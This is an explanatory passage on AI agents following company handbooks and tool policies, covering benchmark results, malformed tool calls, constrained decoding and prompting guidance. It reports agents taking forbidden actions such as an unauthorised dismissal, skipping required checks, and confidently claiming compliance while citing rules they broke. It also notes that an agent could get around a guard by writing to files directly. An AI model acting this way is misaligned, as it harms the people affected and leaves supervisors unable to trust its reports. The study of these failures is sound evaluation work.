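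In the third pattern, the agent skips the check and acts as if the check had passed. In one case, a pharmacy's handbook prohibited sending an insurer lab results more than six months old. The result in the patient's folder was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case without opening the file. This is underuse of a tool where a rule, not the model's judgement, required the check.

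Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini, for example, wrote that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". A supervisor therefore can't rely on such an agent's summary and has to check its log of actions.

The team doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so the examples show that these failures happen but not which one developers should fix first. The categories also overlap. Surge AI's launch post also uses the expense case as an example of a different failure, losing details over a long task, because Opus remembered the rule but lost track of who was who.

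### From 36% to 52%

Panavas and colleagues ran 30 configurations of 20 models four times on each task. A run passed only if it met every criterion. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 36.2% of its runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 21.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 21.5% at both of its reasoning settings. With more reasoning, three Claude models scored two or three points higher and GLM 5.2 scored 2.7 points lower. Each configuration had 260 runs, so three points is about eight runs, and these differences could be due to chance.

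By November 2026, the scores on Surge AI's leaderboard were much higher:

| Family | July 2026 (%) | November 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 21.9 | 5.5: 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 10.4 | 5.5: 47.7 |
| Claude Fable | 5: 36.2 | 5.1: 47.1 |
| Grok | 4.5: 15.8 | 4.7: 44.0 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 10.0 | 4 Argon: 36.6 |
| Muse Spark | 1.1: 13.5 | 1.3: 33.9 |

Every model family improved by at least 10 points, and most by more than 20. The leaderboard shows only six models, none from OpenAI, so OpenAI's newest models either scored below 33.9% or have no result yet.

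Some of the rise could come from developers training models on the benchmark's tasks. The altered handbooks stop a model from passing a new task by memorising an old one, but Surge AI has published all 65 tasks, including the altered handbooks, in a form that developers can use for training. The best models also improved steeply on AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks are private, so training on published tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

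### Why one model can score 98% and 2%

Grok 4.3 scored 98% on τ²-Bench Telecom and 81% on IFBench, but on HANDBOOK.md it passed 1.9% of its runs at a high reasoning setting and 0.8% at the default. The tests differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

Surge AI says τ-bench's policies are three to five pages long, and every task in a domain shares the same one. A model can learn a shared policy through practice, much as models learned IFEval's 25 constraint types, but it has to read a handbook that exists for only one task.

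HANDBOOK.md tasks also take more steps. A run includes about 30 tool calls on average, while telecom repairs need between 2.3 and 6 actions on average, depending on the kind of fault. The 30 calls include file reads and searches, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but each extra step is another chance to lose a detail.

Under strict grading, a run passes only if it meets every criterion, so even occasional failures on individual criteria can greatly lower the pass rate. Tasks had an average of 12.7 criteria. If failures were independent, a model with a 73% chance of meeting each criterion would pass just under 2% of its runs, and one with a 92% chance would pass about 35%. So Grok 4.3 may have done most of what the handbooks required, and the best model of July may have missed only one criterion in twelve.

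Real failures aren't independent. When one failed criterion is forgiven, Opus 4.8's score rises from 21.9% to about 46% and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%, but independent failures would have taken both to roughly 57%. GPT-5.5's failures in particular seem to come in groups, which fits the dismissal case, where one bad decision led to several forbidden actions. When a model failed only one criterion, Panavas and colleagues found that it was often an approval or a hold, which the company would care about most.

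None of these benchmarks varies length, steps and grading separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. In the failed runs, the agents usually found and quoted the right section, which is some evidence that length isn't the main cause. Panavas and colleagues conclude that models treat the handbook as one more source, whose influence fades as the task goes on, rather than as a standing authority. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A simple way to test the effect of length would be to give the agent only the relevant clauses. If scores hardly rose, the handbook's length would not be the problem.

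### Putting the rule in the tool

Panavas and colleagues recommend that companies enforce their most important rules outside the model, with programs that check each tool call before it runs. τ-bench's tools already do some of this. The exchange tool returns an error if the order hasn't been delivered, so an agent that misreads the policy still can't exchange it. But the airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent has to work out the allowance itself.

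A guard for the expense rule might look like this:

```python
def clear_item(item):
    if item.amount > 5000:
        approval = find_approval("#finance-approvals", item.id)
        if (approval is None
                or approval.author == item.spender
                or not is_manager(approval.author)):
            return "Error: this item needs a manager's approval"
    mark_cleared(item)
```

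Opus 4.8 could still have mistaken the analyst for the controller, but the program would have looked up the author's role in the staff directory and refused. A similar guard could have stopped the dismissal by requiring a message from one of the two named people.

The study didn't measure how much guards help, though. This one works only if every route to the accounts goes through `clear_item`. The agents in HANDBOOK.md could also run their own code and write files, so an agent might mark the item as cleared directly in the spreadsheet. Somebody also has to turn the rule into code and update the code whenever the handbook changes. Panavas and colleagues accept that with handbooks this long, relying on the model to obey the text is the "only currently deployable option". That is compatible with using guards if companies write them for the few rules whose violation would do the most harm and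 leave the rest to the model.

Some rules also have legitimate exceptions. In the exit-interview task, the handbook's author had changed the scheduling procedure by email, and the request told the agent to follow her email wherever it conflicted with the handbook. A guard written from the handbook alone would have blocked the correct booking.

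## Can a newer model be worse at writing a tool call?

A guard like the one for the $5,000 expenses is useful only if the model can write a call that the harness accepts. Small models tend to write malformed calls most often, and newer models mostly do better than older ones on broad tests. But in July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher described a tool that two of Anthropic's newest models used worse than their predecessors did.

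### Pi's edit tool

Pi is a coding agent, and its edit tool replaces exact pieces of text in a file. One call can make several replacements, so the arguments include a list called `edits`, in which every item has an old text and a new one. A valid set of arguments might look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "summary.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "MAX_TAGS = 5", "newText": "MAX_TAGS = 7" }
  ]
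}
```

Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that doesn't exist:

```json
{
  "path": "summary.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "MAX_TAGS = 5", "newText": "MAX_TAGS = 7", "requireUnique": true }
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected such calls and prompted the model to retry. *Better Models* lists 16 invented field names, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were byte-for-byte correct. None of the older Claude models had the problem.

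The failures depended on what came before the call. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered them. They appeared only in some long sessions in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher could reproduce the bug only with another user's transcripts. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, in which Anthropic's servers constrain the model's output to the schema as it writes, eliminated the failures in his runs.

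A 20% failure rate is inconvenient but not disastrous. If every retry were equally likely to fail, an edit would take 1.25 attempts on average, and the user would pay and wait for the extra attempts. The figure comes from a single session, and Ronacher doesn't say how many calls it is based on.

### A hypothesis about training

Ronacher's strongest hypothesis is that training caused the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a flatter edit tool that takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` flag. Claude Code's source code isn't public, but he looked through the compressed code Anthropic ships and found that it silently repairs many mistakes. It accepts alternative names for arguments, converts values of the wrong type and drops fields that aren't in the schema.

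Suppose Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in Claude Code or something similar. A call with a stray `requireUnique` would still edit the file and earn the full reward, so training would do little to discourage stray fields. Every successful edit would also strengthen the model's tendency to use the flat format. The model might then do worse with a tool that has the same purpose but a different schema.

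Ronacher also guesses that the names vary so much because the model has learned that an edit can end with one optional field. Pi's format has no such field, so the model would make up a plausible name each time. The position of the stray fields fits this guess. They appear right after a long string of replacement text, where the model must either close the object or write a comma and continue.

This explanation is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis. As Ronacher acknowledges, nobody outside Anthropic knows what its training environments look like. The OpenAI coding models he tried didn't have the problem, but he had no access to GPT-5.6. He also left out Claude Fable because he suspected that its safety classifiers might silently pass his requests to Opus. He doesn't report giving Opus 4.8 the flat format in the session that failed. If the stray fields disappeared, the hypothesis would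 be much stronger, and changing the nesting and the field names separately would show which matters. The hypothesis also doesn't obviously explain why deleting earlier reasoning halved the failure rate.

Pi itself may have contributed to the failures. An earlier release made the `edits` list the only accepted format, because mixing single and multiple edits had caused invalid calls. If Ronacher is right, that fix also moved the tool further from the format Claude knew best. Then, on 20 November 2026, Pi fixed a bug in the schemas it sent to Anthropic's models without strict mode. According to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notes of Pi's developer, these schemas had lacked the rule forbidding extra arguments. The notes don't include the date the bug began. If it was already there in July, Opus 4.8 broke a rule it had never received. That wouldn't explain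 why older models managed without the rule, but it would make the failures weaker evidence about how well newer models follow a schema.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and nobody seems to have published the same test on Opus 5.5 or the newer Fable models. Pi later added strict mode as an experimental option for its main tools. The same release also let Pi accept a single edit where the schema required a list. Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on *Better Models*, asked whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and use the one that suits the model. Claude's own edit tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies a patch.

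### How constrained decoding works

Strict mode appears to use constrained decoding, which changes how the software picks each token of a call:

1. The software turns the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what may come next at each point.
2. Before each token, it works out the set $A$ of tokens that the grammar allows after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
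4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token as usual.

If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the new probability is

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model has just finished the new text in a call to Pi's edit tool and gives a closing brace a probability of 0.8 and a comma 0.2. The item already has both of its fields and the schema allows no others, so the grammar forbids the comma. The brace's probability becomes 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model can't add an extra field such as `requireUnique`.

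Anthropic recommends strict mode to developers who need a guarantee that a tool's inputs match its schema. The guarantee covers field names, types and any fixed list of permitted values, but not whether the values are correct. For example, it can ensure that `oldText` is a string, but not that the string occurs in the file.

A grammar that masks out invalid tokens also can't block a needless call, such as a search for a pancake recipe that is already on the page. Normally the model may either answer in plain text or start a call, so the mask doesn't affect that choice. In the format that OpenAI published for its GPT-OSS models, for example, the model names the tool and writes a marker announcing JSON, and the software can use that marker to switch on the grammar. By then the model has already decided to call the tool. A grammar could forbid plain answers, but then the model would have to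 call a tool every time.

Masking also has drawbacks. It can push a model into text to which it assigned a low probability. If the summariser's schema allowed only "restaurant", "film" and "book" as content types, a model summarising a podcast would have to pick one of them, and the result would be valid but wrong. Strict mode also isn't available for every tool. Anthropic rejects tool definitions that exceed its complexity limits, and Ronacher presumes this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. According to Releasebot, Pi can request strict mode and fall back to ordinary calls when Claude rejects the request. Pi also stopped using strict mode by default with Mistral's models after calls by Mistral Large 4 stalled for minutes.

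### Format rules inside a description

The grammar doesn't enforce rules that the developer writes only in an argument's description. For example, the schema for the summariser's search might define `query` only as a string, while the argument's description includes "use no commas". The grammar would still allow a comma, so keeping commas out depends on the model following the instruction.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) introduced IFEval-FC to test such rules. Each of its 750 cases has one function, a format rule in the description of one of the function's arguments, and a user's request. Many of the rules come from IFEval, and a program checks whether the argument obeys them. Some of the functions come from BFCL, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. GPT-5 also wrote five requests for each function without seeing the format rule, so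 the requests don't already follow it.

The test doesn't measure whether a model chooses to call a tool. Skripko noticed that Anthropic's newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, often asked the user for clarification instead of making the call. That may be sensible, but it would have counted as a failure, so he added a system message telling the model to always call a function and never ask questions. Without that message, the newer Claude models' caution would have made them look worse at writing calls.

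No model scored above 80% overall. The table gives results for four of the 15 rules, with an average calculated from the published scores for all 15. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Rule | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (%) | Claude Opus 4.1 (%) | Opus 4.1 with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 72 | 90 | 82 | 64 | 94 | 96 |
| Number of commas | 28 | 42 | 56 | 44 | 52 | 78 |
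| Number of words in capitals | 64 | 84 | 76 | 76 | 20 | 14 |
| Spacing pattern | 76 | 72 | 88 | 62 | 8 | 24 |
| Average of all 15 rules | 51 | 63 | 78 | 66 | 67 | 72 |

OpenAI's average rose by 12 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 15 to GPT-5. Claude's average barely changed between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 without reasoning, because large gains and losses cancelled out. Opus 4.1 was 30 points better at keeping to a specified number of words, but 56 points worse at following the rule about capitals and 54 points worse at spacing. These losses are more surprising because Opus 4.1 is not Sonnet 3.7's direct successor but belongs to Anthropic's larger line of models.

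Each rule has about 50 cases, so the margin of error is at most 14 points, and losses this large aren't due to chance. They could still have a narrow cause. With five requests per function, the 50 cases come from about ten functions, and a model that misreads one kind of description the same way each time will fail nearly all of them. Something like this probably happened to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the best average, at 80%, but scored 0% on the rule that an argument must contain valid JSON. Skripko doesn't explain any of these results.

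The absolute scores depend on how he selected the cases. He dropped functions when a group of models handled all five requests easily or when a model never made the call. He also removed rules that were too easy, such as writing everything in lowercase, on which models often scored 90% to 100%. A developer whose rules are mostly like these can expect far better than 80%. The newest model in the test is GPT-5, so the test can't confirm or rule out the problem that Ronacher found a year later.

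### Choosing tools without JSON

If following a format takes some of a model's capacity, dropping the format should improve its choice of tools. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tested this by having the model write a short paragraph of reasoning, then a plain list marking every available tool YES or NO. A simple program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and another step writes the reply to the user.

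They compared this method with the usual JSON calls on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two scenarios were customer service at a music venue, with seven tools, and mental health support, with eight. Each had 16 user messages, which needed no tool, one tool or several. The team ran every message five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for 6,400 trials in total. A trial counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

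| Models | JSON calls (%) | Plain list (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 69.1 | 87.5 | 18.4 |
| Closed models | 79.6 | 90.2 | 10.6 |
| Open-weight models | 58.7 | 84.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 6.2 |

The plain list did better with every model, and it still gained 15.4 points after GPT-5 Nano had reworded the prompts and tool descriptions. This is good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that JSON caused the lower scores. The method also separates choosing tools from answering the user, makes the model consider every tool by name and shortens the prompt. Johnson and colleagues include these among the possible causes but don't test them separately. The plain-list prompt also asks the model to reason first, which they don't include but which could help by itself. A useful control would have been the same list of yes-or-no decisions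 written in JSON.

The scoring may also have favoured the plain list. Each trial allowed only one reply, and 14 of the 32 messages needed several tools. A model that calls one tool, reads the result and then calls the next would fail all 14 with JSON, and could score at most 56%. In a real application, some of those models might have called the remaining tools in later replies. The two models that gained most, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 40% and 38% with JSON, so this could explain a good part of their improvement. Johnson and colleagues report that messages needing several tools failed more often with JSON calls.

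All 6,400 trials use the same 32 messages, which the team wrote itself, so the number of trials is less impressive than it sounds. None of the tools takes arguments, so the experiment tests whether a model calls a tool and which one it picks, but not what it puts in the call. A yes-or-no list wouldn't work for Pi's edit tool, which needs the exact text to replace.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the closed models gained less because their developers had already trained them heavily on JSON calls. If so, training can prevent much of the performance loss that a format causes. This fits Ronacher's hypothesis fairly well, since a model could become very good at the formats it was trained on and no better, or even worse, at others.

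### A forced call that switches off reasoning

An interface setting can also make a model generation look better or worse than it is. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households. Its harness forced many models to submit answers through a tool call, which only put the numbers in a fixed format and didn't help with the calculations.

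Forcing the call switched off reasoning for three Claude models. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% this way, ranking 20th of 46 models. When PolicyEngine reran it with the `auto` setting, which lets the model decide whether to make the call, Opus 5 scored 90.0% and would have ranked tenth.

Opus 5.5 rejects forced calls, so PolicyEngine had it answer with a plain JSON object, which left its reasoning on, and it scored 93.7%. That is 9.7 points above Opus 5's leaderboard score but only 3.7 points above its rerun, so about six points of the apparent progress came from the setting. The 3.7-point difference isn't exact either, because the two models submitted their answers in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 90.8% with a JSON object and 91.7% with an optional call. PolicyEngine labels the affected scores and plans to move every model to `auto` in the next version.

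Other testers could easily miss the problem. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's servers, states that reasoning isn't compatible with forced tool use. But documentation from the software company Narrative warns that a model may skip its reasoning when it receives a request that combines the two. The answers then get measurably worse, and nothing in the response shows why. Narrative now returns an error instead.

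Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects forced calls. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises developers to leave the setting on `auto`, turn on strict mode and ask for the call in words. If the application needs a tool on a particular turn, the developer can add a system message that names the tool and tells Claude to begin its response with the call.

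## Does better instruction following improve the decision to call a tool?

Developers can write rules for some tool decisions but must leave the rest to the model. The usual argument that better instruction following improves tool decisions relies on the cases those rules cover.

### Tool policy as a program

Robert Glaser, who built the bookmark summariser Cerebro, made this argument in October 2025 in *The End of Shouting*. Older models followed the general direction of a prompt but missed its nested conditions, so developers divided the work among several programs. One classified the page, another passed it to a specialised agent, and later steps called the tools. Glaser argues that GPT-5, with reasoning on, follows nested rules precisely enough for a single prompt to replace much of this setup. For example, the developer can write that if a link is a podcast, the model should use a certain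 tool to find the transcript.

If Glaser is right, good tool decisions depend largely on how well the developer writes the instructions. He recommends that a tool policy list the allowed tools, set a limit such as two calls, state the conditions for each call and give instructions for when a tool fails. A model that follows the whole policy makes the calls the developer wanted, and the developer can fix a bad decision by editing a sentence in the policy.

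Glaser's evidence is two benchmarks and Cerebro's card for the restaurant Bardele. For the card, GPT-5 classified the page, searched for critics' opinions as the rule required and formatted the links correctly. In October 2025, GPT-5 led IFBench and τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates a telephone help desk with a written policy. Glaser takes GPT-5's 87% score on the telecom test as a sign that tool calls driven by a policy stay reliable even in complicated conversations.

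The mechanism is surely real, since a model that loses track of the restaurant rule can't follow it. But we can't tell from one good card how often the rule works, so the general claim depends on the benchmarks.

### IFBench and the telecom test side by side

The table lists the scores from Glaser's article alongside later ones. The later scores on the two tests don't always come from the same models.

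| Family | IFBench, October 2025 (%) | Telecom, October 2025 (%) | IFBench, May 2026 (%) | Telecom, later models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 61–74 | 84–87 | 74–76 | |
| Claude | 54–57 | 71–78 | 54–59 | 90 |
| Gemini | 52–54 | 46 | 77–78 | 87 |
| Grok | 51 | | 81–83 | 93–98 |

In October 2025, GPT, Claude and Gemini ranked in the same order on IFBench and telecom, but Claude and Gemini were at most five points apart on IFBench and at least 25 points apart on telecom. If instruction following, as IFBench measures it, mainly determined the telecom scores, the two families should have been close on telecom too. Glaser noted the exception himself, writing that developers found Claude reliable in workflows with tools despite its lower IFBench scores.

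The later scores are mixed too. Gemini's scores rose steeply on both tests, which fits his argument. Claude's IFBench scores hardly moved while its best telecom score rose from 78% to 90%, so a model family can get much better at a tool benchmark with little improvement on IFBench.

Three families are also too few for a matching order to mean much. If the two tests were unrelated, three families would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. Adding more GPT-5 variants wouldn't help, because models from one developer share most of their training and aren't independent evidence.

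A different tool benchmark can even reverse the result. Four of the models with IFBench scores from May 2026 also took Surge AI's test with long company handbooks. On IFBench the order was Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the handbook test it was GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

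$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{4 \times 15} = -0.8,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. It would be silly to conclude that following instructions makes agents worse. With four models, a correlation at least this far from zero turns up by chance one time in three, and two more successful runs for Gemini would have changed it to −0.4. The positive correlation in October deserves the same caution.

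Even a strong correlation across many models would not establish its cause, because a developer with more computing power and better data might improve both skills separately. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding and tools. This is an informed opinion, not an experimental result, and it concerns the effect of tool training on instruction following, not the reverse. Still, it gives a reason to expect the two scores to diverge, as Claude's did.

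The telecom test also covers only part of the question. Its policy sets out the troubleshooting procedure, so the test mainly measures whether a model makes the calls a rule requires while guiding a customer. It hardly measures how a model decides whether to call a tool when no rule applies.

### What developers advise their customers

AI companies publish guides to rewriting prompts for each new model, and much of the advice concerns tool calls. The companies write from first-hand experience and have access to far more usage data than any outside researcher. But the guides contain almost no measurements, and the companies are also promoting the new models.

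Older models often failed to call a tool when they should have, so developers used capital letters and repeated commands in their prompts, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, and such wording may now make them call tools too often. Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. For Opus 4.6, it also advises removing instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", which it says cause unnecessary calls.

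A model that makes extra calls when told "If in doubt, use the tool" is following the instruction. By contrast, "You MUST use this tool when..." and "Use this tool when..." state the same condition, so a perfectly literal model would make the same calls under both. If softer wording reduces the calls, as Anthropic suggests, the model must have been treating the emphasis as a reason to call the tool outside the stated condition. Better instruction following should fix that error.

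Anthropic's next release calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, according to the company's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. A developer who wants more searches now has to explain when and why to search. A prompt softened for Opus 4.6 might produce too few calls on Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* still lists tool use among the behaviours that most often need tuning. Anthropic tells developers to assume that any advice naming a model was measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another.

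OpenAI gives similar advice. *Using GPT-5.5* describes a model that reads prompts literally and thoroughly, and suggests starting with a fresh, short prompt rather than carrying over old instructions. It recommends keeping words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for requirements that have no exceptions, and using decision rules for judgement calls, including when to search or use a tool.

One of OpenAI's examples is a "retrieval budget", a rule for when to stop searching. The model starts with one broad search and searches again only in certain cases, such as when the results don't answer the core question, a required date is missing or the user asked for an exhaustive list. It must not search again merely to improve its phrasing. The model can check most of these conditions by reading the request and the search results. None requires it to estimate what it learned in training, so a model that reads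 carefully and follows instructions should be able to apply them.

Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its own products, reports in *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+* that GPT-5 put the literal instruction first, while GPT-5.1 and later models put the user's apparent intent first. This makes it hard to say that newer models are simply more literal. They follow complete instructions more closely than GPT-5, but they fill in gaps, and they may merge or reorder steps when instructions are ambiguous. Microsoft suggests adding a temporary header to old prompts to make the newer models behave more like GPT-5.

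This is compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 if models have come to follow explicit instructions more exactly while improvising more where the prompt gives none. An instruction like "Search the web if the item is a restaurant" would then become more reliable with each generation, while "Search where appropriate" would give newer models more room to decide for themselves, which could make their decisions better or worse. The advice may not hold for the newest models, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now covers the successors of GPT-5.5.

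Thariq Shihipar reports in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that by July the company had removed more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced a rule against writing code comments by default with an instruction to match the comments in the surrounding code. The old prompt also sometimes repeated instructions on using tools, which now appear only in the tools' descriptions.

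The deletion suggests that the newer models didn't need most of those rules. It is weaker evidence about tool decisions, because Anthropic changed many things at once and reports only coding results. An agent could make needless calls and still finish the code correctly.

### Changing the rule and nothing else

A controlled experiment would keep the model and the tasks fixed and change only the instruction about tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* did this with six open-weight models, using prompts that ranged from requiring tools to forbidding them.

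Qwen3-32B made 2,404 tool calls on 2,250 tasks when it had no special instruction, and 2,394 when it was told to use tools "only if necessary". It may still have followed the instruction, if it judged all those calls necessary. The instruction relies on the model to judge whether it needs a tool, and following the instruction faithfully doesn't improve that judgement.

Compliance with the ban on tool calls is easier to grade. Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls when the prompt forbade them. Better instruction following would have prevented them, but it would probably have made the answers worse. Across the six models, the ban cut accuracy by 28.7 points on average, and by 41.4 points on the hard tasks, which the models could rarely solve without tools.

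The researchers also tested 450 tasks with three linked steps. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Instruction about tools | Qwen3-4B: calls | Qwen3-4B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.3 70B: calls | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 2,002 | 76.1 | 1,243 | 77.8 |
| No special instruction | 1,719 | 82.1 | 985 | 62.4 |
| Only if necessary | 1,390 | 84.3 | 793 | 60.9 |
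| Expensive, use sparingly | 83 | 83.6 | 347 | 67.6 |
| Forbidden | 13 | 75.9 | 385 | 36.7 |

Both models followed the mandatory rule to some extent, since both made more calls under it, but Llama's accuracy rose by 15 points while Qwen's fell by six. Without the rule, Llama had been calling tools too rarely on these tasks, so the extra calls helped. Qwen was already making almost four calls per task and could do most of the work without tools. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen made 95% fewer calls and did slightly better.

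The same instruction can therefore help one model and harm another, and how faithfully each model follows it doesn't determine whether it helps. These are small or fairly old open-weight models, so the numbers won't carry over to GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment also varies the rule rather than the model's ability to follow rules. Testing the effect of that ability would require training a model to follow instructions better and then examining its tool calls.

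### Surge AI's training experiments

Surge AI has come closest to testing this. Mehta and colleagues at the company report two training experiments in one paper, though its summary can easily be read as describing a single result. In one, the company trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 prompts written like those in ComplexConstraints. In the other, it trained GLM 4.6, a model almost 90 times larger, in CoreCraft, a simulated company where the model works by calling tools. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, an earlier paper on the simulation, also reports the gains on outside tool benchmarks. Surge AI later ran a similar experiment with Qwen3.5-122B on office tasks that usually take at least 25 rounds of tool calls.

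| Training | Gains on instruction-following tests (points) | Gains on tool tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompts with many constraints | AdvancedIF 8.4; MultiChallenge 10.1 | Not reported |
| GLM 4.6, simulated company with tools | Not reported | BFCL Parallel 4.5; τ²-Bench Retail 7.4; Toolathlon 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, office tasks with tools | Not reported | BFCL-V4 3.5; τ²-Bench 5.3; Toolathlon 9.6 |

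The top right cell, which would answer the question, is empty. All the gains on τ²-Bench and BFCL come from models that were trained with tools.

Training on constraints should still help a model keep following a tool policy, which usually sits in the system prompt and has to stay in effect throughout a long conversation. This training nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's score for retaining earlier instructions on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, from 23.6% to 45.7%. It also raised the model's score for obeying a system prompt on AdvancedIF from 22.5% to 34.9%. Mehta and colleagues caution that they trained the model only once, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

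The tool-trained models could have improved for reasons unrelated to following rules. BFCL Parallel tests requests that need several calls, so it doesn't measure whether a model recognises that a call is unnecessary. GPT-4o did almost as well on the original retail tasks without the policy as with it, which suggests that a model can improve on such tasks without following the policy any better. GLM's training rewarded applying company policy, among many other things, but nobody has separated the effect of that reward from the effect of practice with tools.

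Surge AI did find one change in whether the model makes a call at all. In one task, the agent had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of changes to a file. Before the full training, the model gathered the right evidence but never called the tool to write the file. Afterwards, it wrote the file and checked it. Training with tools can therefore correct one kind of underuse, although this task plainly required the call and the model didn't have to judge its own knowledge.

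Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing broad gains, and it chose which benchmarks to report. But the outside benchmarks are public, and every reported result improved in both tool experiments, so practice with tools probably carries over to other tool tasks.

### From a rule to a valid call

Breaking a decision into steps shows more exactly where instruction following can help. Suppose the page is a restaurant's website and the summariser's prompt requires a search for restaurants. The model has to recognise that the page is about a restaurant ($C$), recall the rule after reading the page ($R$), act on it by starting a call ($A$) and write a valid call ($V$). The chance that all of this happens is

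$$P(C)\;P(R \mid C)\;P(A \mid C, R)\;P(V \mid C, R, A).$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, so multiplying them gives the exact probability that all the steps go well, even if the steps aren't independent. The following numbers are made up, and the newer model differs from the older one only in recalling rules and acting on them.

| Step | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
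| Recognise the condition | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall the rule | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Act on it | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Write a valid call | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Better instruction following raises the figure from 76% to 89%, as two modest improvements combine into a large one. Even if the newer model always recalled the rule and acted on it, it would reach only 92%, because it would still misread some pages and format some calls incorrectly.

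Recalling a rule and acting on it are separate steps in practice, too. In the handbook test, GPT-5.5 noted that the authorisation for a dismissal was missing but went ahead anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 instead mistook a junior analyst's approval for a manager's, a recognition error that perfect instruction following wouldn't have prevented.

Developers can define terms in the prompt so that the model relies somewhat less on recognition and more on instruction following. Microsoft recommends this for models that infer missing details. The summariser's prompt could specify that a magazine's review of a restaurant counts as a restaurant, and the model would then only have to apply the definition. Instruction following also helps the model write the call if the tool's description contains format rules, such as a ban on commas. Constrained decoding enforces field names and types without relying on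 instruction following.

In the coffee grinder example, the model has no rule to recall or obey. Even if a model contains information about whether it needs a tool, remembering the system prompt better wouldn't obviously make it act on that information.

### Perfect obedience to "always search"

If a developer writes "always search before answering" and 40 of 100 questions need a search, a model that follows the instruction perfectly searches 100 times. It makes all 40 needed searches and gets a perfect score for instruction following, but the other 60 searches are unnecessary.

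It may also be worse than a less obedient model. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the rule gives the right decision, $b$ the share on which the model decides correctly when left alone, and $f$ the share on which it follows the rule. If whether it follows the rule has nothing to do with the question, its share of correct decisions is

$$fq + (1-f)b = b + f(q-b).$$

Better instruction following helps when $q$ is greater than $b$ and hurts when $q$ is smaller. Suppose the model decides correctly on 76 of the 100 questions when left alone. The rule "always search" is right on the 40 questions that need a search. A narrower rule that requires a search only for prices and opening hours might trigger one for 36 of those 40 questions and 6 of the other 60, so it would be right on 90.

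| How often the model obeys | Correct decisions with "always search" (%) | Correct decisions with the narrower rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76 | 76 |
| Half the time | 58 | 83 |
| Nine times in ten | 44 | 89 |
| Always | 40 | 90 |

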